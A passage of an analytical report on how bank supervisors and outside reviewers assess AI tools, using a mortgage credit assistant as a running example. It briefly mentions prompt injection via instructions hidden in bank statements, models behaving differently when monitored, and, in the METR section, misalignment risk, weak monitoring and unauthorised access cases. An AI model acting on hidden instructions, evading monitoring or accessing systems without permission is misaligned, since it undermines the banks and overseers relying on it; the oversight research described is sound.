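This example does not justify putting the credit assistant in a low-risk tier. Although the assistant only drafts, a draft can decide whether someone gets a mortgage. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that a bank may weigh, including the effect on customers, the sensitivity of the data and whether a decision can be reversed. On most of these factors, the assistant should rank well above a tool that drafts internal memos.

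The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, someone reviews and approves each output before use. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The bank can choose between them partly by the volume of work, and an examiner can use that volume to check the bank's claim. At 50,000 applications a year and 220 working days, the bank handles about 227 drafts a day. If two officers sign them all, working on nothing else for seven hours a day, they have less than four minutes for each draft. An examiner would have good reason to doubt that they compare each figure with the payslips, even if the bank calls this a human in the loop.

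Five components bear most directly on the kinds of evidence that validators and vendors produce.

| Component | The OCC's approach | What an examiner might ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk management | Some principles may be instructive; scope, frequency and independence can vary with the consequences, the rate of change, the variability of output and reliance on outside models | A validation report on the version now in use, and the bank's rule for retesting after an update |
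| Performance monitoring | Metrics and thresholds should fit the use, and should cover rare events as well as average results | Monthly error rates, and a separate search for invented debts |
| Testing | Range, rigour, frequency and independence may depend on materiality | The test plan, the applications used and the results for each version |
| Documentation and auditability | Part of the assurance pillar | Records complete enough to reconstruct one refused application |
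| Internal audit and independent challenge | Part of the assurance pillar | An objection from someone outside the project, and what the bank changed as a result |

The right-hand column is an inference from the OCC's approach, and an examiner may ask for less. The component on model risk management gives banks the most latitude. SR 11-7 treated independence as a condition of effective challenge, whereas a bank may now decide that a particular use needs less independence. For a rented model that changes every quarter, a quick test by the project team after each update and a slower independent review once a year might well catch more faults than the annual review alone. The bank should keep the two sets of results separate so that a reader can tell whether the project team or the independent reviewers found each fault.

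The added attention to rare events is useful because an average error rate of 2% can hide a fault that affects one applicant in 5,000.

### How much weight the framework carries

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and the framework creates no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's summary of the OCC's announcements, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks also do not have to set a separate limit for AI risk. But banks typically follow such guidance closely, as Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, and a compliance department that knows what examiners may consider will prepare answers. Banks complained that SR 11-7 had come to work like a rulebook. Bulletin 2026-54 could do the same, although the OCC wrote it mostly in terms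 of what a bank "may" do and plans to revise it regularly.

Another change in 2026 makes that less likely. In late August the OCC and the FDIC adopted new standards for when examiners may criticise a bank. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of processes and documentation. An examiner who used the November framework and found that a bank had no test report for its credit assistant could therefore struggle to criticise the bank. The examiner would need to connect the missing report to a material financial risk or a breach of law. A few wrongly refused mortgages would pose little threat to a large bank's finances, even if they mattered a great deal to the applicants.

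### The state examiners' guide

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide with the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. The guide covers generative AI, which the federal agencies had left outside their model-risk guidance (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

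Most state-chartered banks are far below the $30 billion threshold, so SR 26-2 would seldom have helped them much even if it had covered language models. For a small bank, the state guide is probably the more practical of the two examiner documents, because staff can use its list of documents to decide what to request from a vendor before signing a contract. Vendors don't have to provide the documents just because they are on the list, but banks may have more success if 50 of them ask for the same test report than if each asks for something different.

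### An industry framework with 230 control objectives

Banks that want more detail than either guide offers can use a financial-services version of NIST's voluntary framework. *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Roundup*, from the newsletter stayblog, reports that the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit formed by financial firms, published it in February 2026 with backing from the Treasury and the FDIC. More than 100 financial institutions took part, according to the Treasury partnership's description, reproduced in Mondaq's *AI in the Crosshairs*. The framework follows the structure of NIST's and adds 230 control objectives, an average of about three for each of NIST's 72 items.

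A control objective describes something a firm should have in place, such as a process for approving changes to a model. The framework includes a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix that links risks to controls, a guidebook and a reference guide. A bank that had just started using a credit assistant could use the questionnaire to assess its level of AI adoption before turning to the matrix.

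The objectives make it easier to see which records are missing, but a bank can meet them, or NIST's own items, and still use a bad system. Counting the objectives met would be especially misleading, because a bank that met 220 of the 230 might have missed the ten that matter most for lending.

Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes an AI Lexicon from a public-private group that the Treasury formed. The lexicon is for bank managers and examiners, both of whom are still learning the terms. Common definitions would help because a bank and its examiner could disagree about whether a tool counts as generative under SR 26-2.

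### Flexible principles or a missing standard

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, is the most senior supporter of a flexible approach. In a July 2026 speech, she argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Two months earlier, according to Quartz, she said that banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks to guide their use of AI. The OCC calls its own approach technology-neutral. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, contends in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the recent federal guidance did not set rules.

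One argument for flexibility is that SR 11-7's annual cycle worked badly in practice for rented language models. Another is that detailed testing rules could lock in methods that soon stop working, as benchmarks do when models have already seen the questions.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts much of this. It argues that strict application of SR 11-7 to language models was slowing careful use of them, and that the regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit. But it objects that they put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask a bank, on safety and soundness grounds, how it tests and challenges its generative AI, and the bank has no agreed standard on which to base its answer.

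State attorneys general have warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system, while federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies to withdraw policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. She said the policies could obstruct the oversight that fast-rising AI risks require (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

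The criticism is weaker now than it was in April. The state guide and the OCC framework give examiners common questions, so two banks with similar products should get broadly similar requests. Neither document defines a good answer. A bank that finds errors in 2% of its drafts still cannot look up whether that rate is acceptable, though SR 11-7 did not set an acceptable rate either.

The agencies' reason for excluding language models is also less convincing than the general case for flexibility. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, lets banks vary the rigour of their checks and sets no fixed schedule, so including language models would have imposed very little on banks. The agencies could reply that banks had treated the previous guidance as compulsory and would have done so again. American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found SR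 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act, although it was labelled guidance. The Act's definition of a rule covers much non-binding guidance, so the finding does not show that SR 11-7 was enforceable. It does support the worry that guidance described as voluntary may not be voluntary in practice.

### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Supervisors in three other financial centres have chosen to cover language models, by different routes.

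| | UK | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority | Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Guidelines on AI risk management, from the Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| Status | In effect since 17 May 2024 | Final text of September 2025, taking effect on 1 May 2027 | Proposed in November 2025, with comments until 31 January 2026 and a planned transition of 12 months |
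| Who it covers | Banks with approval to use their own models for capital requirements | Federally regulated financial institutions | All financial institutions |
| Language models | No separate rules, but the definition of a model includes qualitative output | AI and machine learning methods are part of the definition | Names generative AI and AI agents |

The British definition of a model settles whether text output can count, a question that troubled US banks under SR 11-7. It allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so a system that drafts credit assessments is not excluded merely because it produces text. British banks must also consider applying some of the same controls to important rule-based calculations that are not models, which SR 26-2 leaves out. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, so a supervisor has a particular person to question about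 a poor validation.

Canada's definition of a model covers techniques that process input data to generate results, whether or not those results are estimates, so it would include the credit assistant. Canadian banks must scale their checks to the risk of each model, much as under SR 26-2, but the two countries differ on whether model-risk guidance should cover language models.

Singapore's proposal covers AI rather than models in general. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its possible impact, complexity and the firm's reliance on it, and then apply controls from development to retirement. They would not need to decide whether a draft is a quantitative estimate, but they would need to decide what counts as AI. A bank with a scorecard and a credit assistant may also have to run two overlapping processes.

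These documents weaken the claim that language models change too fast for general guidance. The British principles, SS1/23, date from May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Banks can still apply them to a model released this year because they contain little about any particular technology. For the same reason, they give a validator no method for checking a draft. A bank operating in London and New York could reasonably use SS1/23 as its internal standard in both.

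### How EU banking rules absorb part of the AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies the credit assistant as high-risk regardless of the bank supervisor's view. But it lets financial institutions meet some of its requirements by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

| Provision | Duty | Treatment of financial institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17(4) | The provider runs a quality management system | Following the banking rules on internal governance counts as compliance, except for risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting |
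| Article 19(2) | The provider keeps the system's logs | The institution keeps them with its other records under financial services law |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system | Following the banking rules on internal governance counts as compliance |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs it controls | The institution keeps them with its other records under financial services law |
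| Article 72(4) | The provider sets up a monitoring system and plan | The institution may build the required elements into existing systems and plans if the level of protection is equivalent |

Articles 17(4), 19(2) and 72(4) help a bank only if it is the provider, for example because it built the assistant itself. If it buys the assistant, the software vendor must meet the provider duties in full, and the bank can use only the two provisions in Article 26.

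Article 26(5) also exempts the bank from more than Article 72(4) does. Under Article 72(4), the bank still has to produce every required element of a monitoring plan, though it may put them in a document it already has. Under Article 26(5), it need not show separately that it monitored the assistant, as long as it followed the banking rules on governance. Legislators wrote those rules mainly to keep banks sound, so a bank could follow them carefully and never compare the assistant's errors for different groups of applicants. The vendor would then have to find any difference through its own monitoring, using data that the bank may not supply.

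In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law, focusing on creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring. The EBA found no significant contradictions and described the Act as complementary to the existing law, although banks may need some effort to combine the two. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines. For 2026 and 2027 it planned to promote cooperation between bank supervisors and the authorities that enforce the AI Act, which will often be departments of the same institution.

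The two sets of rules do not contradict each other, so a bank can obey both at once, but evidence prepared for one may not satisfy the other. The EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination call on banks that use automated models in lending to understand them, check the quality of their data and guard against bias. A bank could reuse that work for the credit assistant. The guidelines do not require a declared level of accuracy or a test against thresholds fixed in advance, so a bank that had become the provider would need to add both.

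## Surveys and audits of what firms record

Outsiders know much less about the records firms keep than about the records supervisors want. The public evidence consists mostly of practitioners' remarks, documents that model developers chose to publish, and a few reviews by evaluators and auditors. Hardly any of it concerns credit tools.

### Practitioners' accounts in NIST AI 800-4

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release. Staff from more than ten federal agencies took part, along with about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) combines notes from the workshops with excerpts from 87 papers and sorts them into six kinds of monitoring.

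| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | What it might mean for the credit assistant | A difficulty that participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of drafts with a wrong income | Correct answers to check against are late, costly or missing |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Failed requests and slow drafts | Logs are scattered across separate machines and services |
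| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Officers' corrections | Users ignore surveys, or only the unhappy ones answer |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Instructions hidden in bank statements | A model may behave differently when it is monitored |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Whether each draft has a log entry that the bank still holds | Policies change and differ between places |
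| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Refusals by region across all client banks | A harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one case |

Participants generally wanted monitoring standards but had none they trusted. Some did not know what to measure, or what their organisation planned to do once it detected an anomaly. One complained that each use of AI had its own logic for calculating metrics, which made it hard to build a shared monitoring platform. NIST's Measure function leaves the choice of metrics to the organisation, so it does not solve this problem.

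Scattered logs would affect the credit assistant because the bank, the vendor and the model developer may each hold part of the record of one draft. A shared case number helps only with systems the bank knows about. Participants also described employees who have approved AI tools at work but still use personal accounts for some questions, and the employer has no log of those conversations.

Companies also share little information with each other. A developer does not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports what it finds. Deployers told NIST that they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Participants saw few incentives to report incidents, and some firms have reasons to withhold useful facts that would embarrass them.

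Privacy law and contracts limit what even willing companies can share with each other. Activity logs may contain personal data that a firm cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing the logs. Removing names does not always prevent identification. If only one applicant at a small branch asked for a mortgage of €412,500 in March, the amount alone would identify that person.

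Some obstacles were more commercial or administrative than technical. One participant said that customers have to want monitoring enough to pay for it. Another said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research. By then, a vendor that updates its model every quarter could have replaced the version to be studied.

Compliance and operations made up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the papers than the other topics did. The remarks on compliance were mainly about what to check, and less about how. This could mean that firms neglect compliance monitoring, or that NIST invited more engineers and researchers than compliance officers. The EU's high-risk rules were also more than a year away. AI 800-4 is therefore weak evidence about how well firms are preparing for Article 72. One participant asked a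 question that any supervisor might ask: "How do we trust internal compliance monitoring when there are many compliance failures?"

The study has other limits. The attendance figures for the three workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216, but the methods appendix gives a total of more than 250. NIST did not record the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. It invited people who already knew about monitoring to the two smaller workshops, so firms that do none were probably missing. Most importantly, NIST collected descriptions of problems but did not count how many firms had them. If 30 people mention scattered logs, the problem is familiar, but those people could come from 30 firms or from five.

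### A canvass of 13 banks

Risk.net canvassed 13 banks and found that two validated language models by default. Even if the 13 were a random sample, the share among all banks could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%. The sample was not random, since it included some of the world's largest banks and depended on which banks were willing to answer.

The answers are also hard to compare. A bank that decides case by case according to risk might validate nine of its ten language-model tools or only one. The answers date from the months when US regulators were replacing SR 11-7, so some banks may have changed their policy since.

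Whether a bank validates a tool before use also reveals little about whether it monitors the tool afterwards. A better survey would ask each bank how many language-model applications it runs, how many have a validation report on the current version, and how many had their error rate measured in the last quarter. A supervisor could check an answer such as 40 applications, 25 validation reports and six error rates.

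### What model developers disclose

Researchers can study model developers without relying on interviews by scoring what the companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an annual study that does this. The index covers 15 major areas, including access to the model and monitoring after release, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

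The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, how people used their main models, and the effects of that use. They tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with limited detail on methods and limited involvement of outsiders. A bank would therefore find plenty of test scores in this material but few figures on how the model performed with real customers.

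The fall of 18 points partly reflects changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new indicators, including some on usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It covered 13 companies. If those three were the only newcomers and the other ten still averaged 58, the overall average could not have fallen below

(10 × 58 + 3 × 0)/13 = 44.6,

even if the newcomers had scored zero. On that assumption, something else must also have lowered the average. Harder indicators, the loss of high-scoring companies from the sample and greater secrecy are all possible, and the two averages alone cannot separate them.

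Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than the rest. The gap was especially large for upstream matters, meaning the data, labour and computing power that go into building a model. On these, the four business-to-business companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine. The credit vendor buys from such a company, and knowing where the model's training data came from would help it judge whether its test questions had leaked, but not whether last month's update made the model worse at reading tables.

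The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed what 13 providers do after they release a model, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya read more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see whether providers share usage information, support research into effects on society, and report incidents and policy violations, among other practices.

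Studies of this kind are easy to repeat, and anyone can check the scoring against the same public documents. However, their scores don't show whether a company keeps no monitoring data or keeps excellent data and publishes none. The EU AI Office can ask for the unpublished material, so it may judge a low-scoring company very differently.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

METR has seen some of that unpublished material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. The part on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and a model it calls only "Model 2".

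Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026. They agreed mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

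The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report and did not go through the underlying logs. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Still, a right of veto makes it hard to know how much to infer from a sample of such reviews, because a very damaging one might never be published.

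In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

The sample size probably mattered more than the miscount. If ten employees answer and none thinks the model could do their job, the share of all staff who think it could may still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. With nine answers and one blank, the limit rises only to 28%. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A credit vendor could similarly have an assistant that works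 well but a test file that doesn't establish this.

In November METR published two more documents after getting much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

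Wider access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but the public could see less of the evidence behind it. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A bank validator who sees a vendor's confidential test files could do the same, listing each file, what it is relevant to and whether the bank's examiners may read it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (spring 2026) found the evidence generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outside review can also bring out cases that a company's own search missed. For example, Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access while gathering files for METR.

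*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing developers is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute. It adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This objection is weaker for a credit assistant, because an auditor can check the claim that 94% of drafts copy every figure correctly by re-marking 300 of them within a week or two.

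### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The law applies to more than language models. CIO Dive reports that its definition covers computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics, so an old-fashioned scoring formula can fall under it. The law is useful here as a test of how firms behave when they must publish potentially embarrassing results.

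The audits measure one kind of bias, unequal selection rates. An auditor divides each group's rate by the rate for the group the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has used as a rule of thumb to identify possible discrimination. The required audits cover only race and gender, so they do not show how the tool treats older or disabled applicants. They also do not measure whether it picks people who can do the job.

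Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%). Most of the published audits met the federal rule of thumb, although other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. The researchers inferred that employers were more likely to publish good results than bad ones, because a lawyer may consider it safer to break the city's law than to give a plaintiff evidence of discrimination.

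A small difference in willingness to publish can badly distort the published pass rate. Suppose 200 employers each have one covered tool, and half of the tools fall short. If 9% of employers with good results publish them and 1% of those with bad results do, the public will see nine good audits and one bad one, a pass rate of 90% when the true rate is 50%.

The 5% figure cannot show how many employers broke the law, because many may have used no covered tool. An outsider searching websites cannot tell these employers apart from those that used one and did not disclose it. This is also a serious problem for the city, because an inspector who relies on published audits has nothing to examine when a firm publishes none.

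In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. Auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer protection department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints. The department's own paperwork was also incomplete, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

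The 17 cases were only potential breaches, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many of the city's employers comply. Comparing the two reviews is more informative than either count, because two public bodies looked for the same kind of breach and got very different results. A low number of recorded violations may therefore depend more on who inspected the firms than on how well the firms complied.

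EU vendors will have less reason to hide bad results, because the technical file goes only to authorities that request it, not to the public. They could still write a flattering file and expect nobody to read it, so the financial supervisor would need to request files even from vendors that have drawn no complaints. The EU database where providers register high-risk systems should at least give it a list of vendors to ask.

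### How far the studies agree

The workshops, the disclosure studies and METR's reviews all found that evidence was weakest for the period after release. Practitioners said that logs were scattered and that companies shared little. Developers published test results but little about use and effects. METR, which had access to withheld examples, had a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than someone with only the public information would have had.

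These findings are not fully independent. Pratt, who worked on the Partnership on AI review, commented on a draft of AI 800-4, and NIST began its literature search from five papers, including an earlier one by him and Tanjaya. Rao and colleagues also quote the 2024 edition of the transparency index. METR and the New York auditors both found problems that the responsible body had missed or understated. Their agreement is stronger evidence because they examined different organisations for different purposes.

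Outside review seems to be the most reliable of these methods for judging a particular firm, provided the reviewer can see the records and publish the result. METR has technical expertise that a city department may lack, but it doesn't have a state auditor's legal powers. Practitioners' accounts remain the best source on why records are missing, since a reviewer who sees only that they are missing may never learn the reason. NIST still lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing as an open question.

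None of these methods has measured the share of AI-assisted decisions with a complete record, which is the figure a bank supervisor would most want. The supervisor could estimate it fairly easily by drawing 200 mortgage applications at random from a bank's loan files and asking the bank and the vendor for the log of each draft. The sample should come from the loan files because a sample of the logs would miss any draft that the system failed to record. If 190 of the 200 records were complete, the estimated rate would be 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%.
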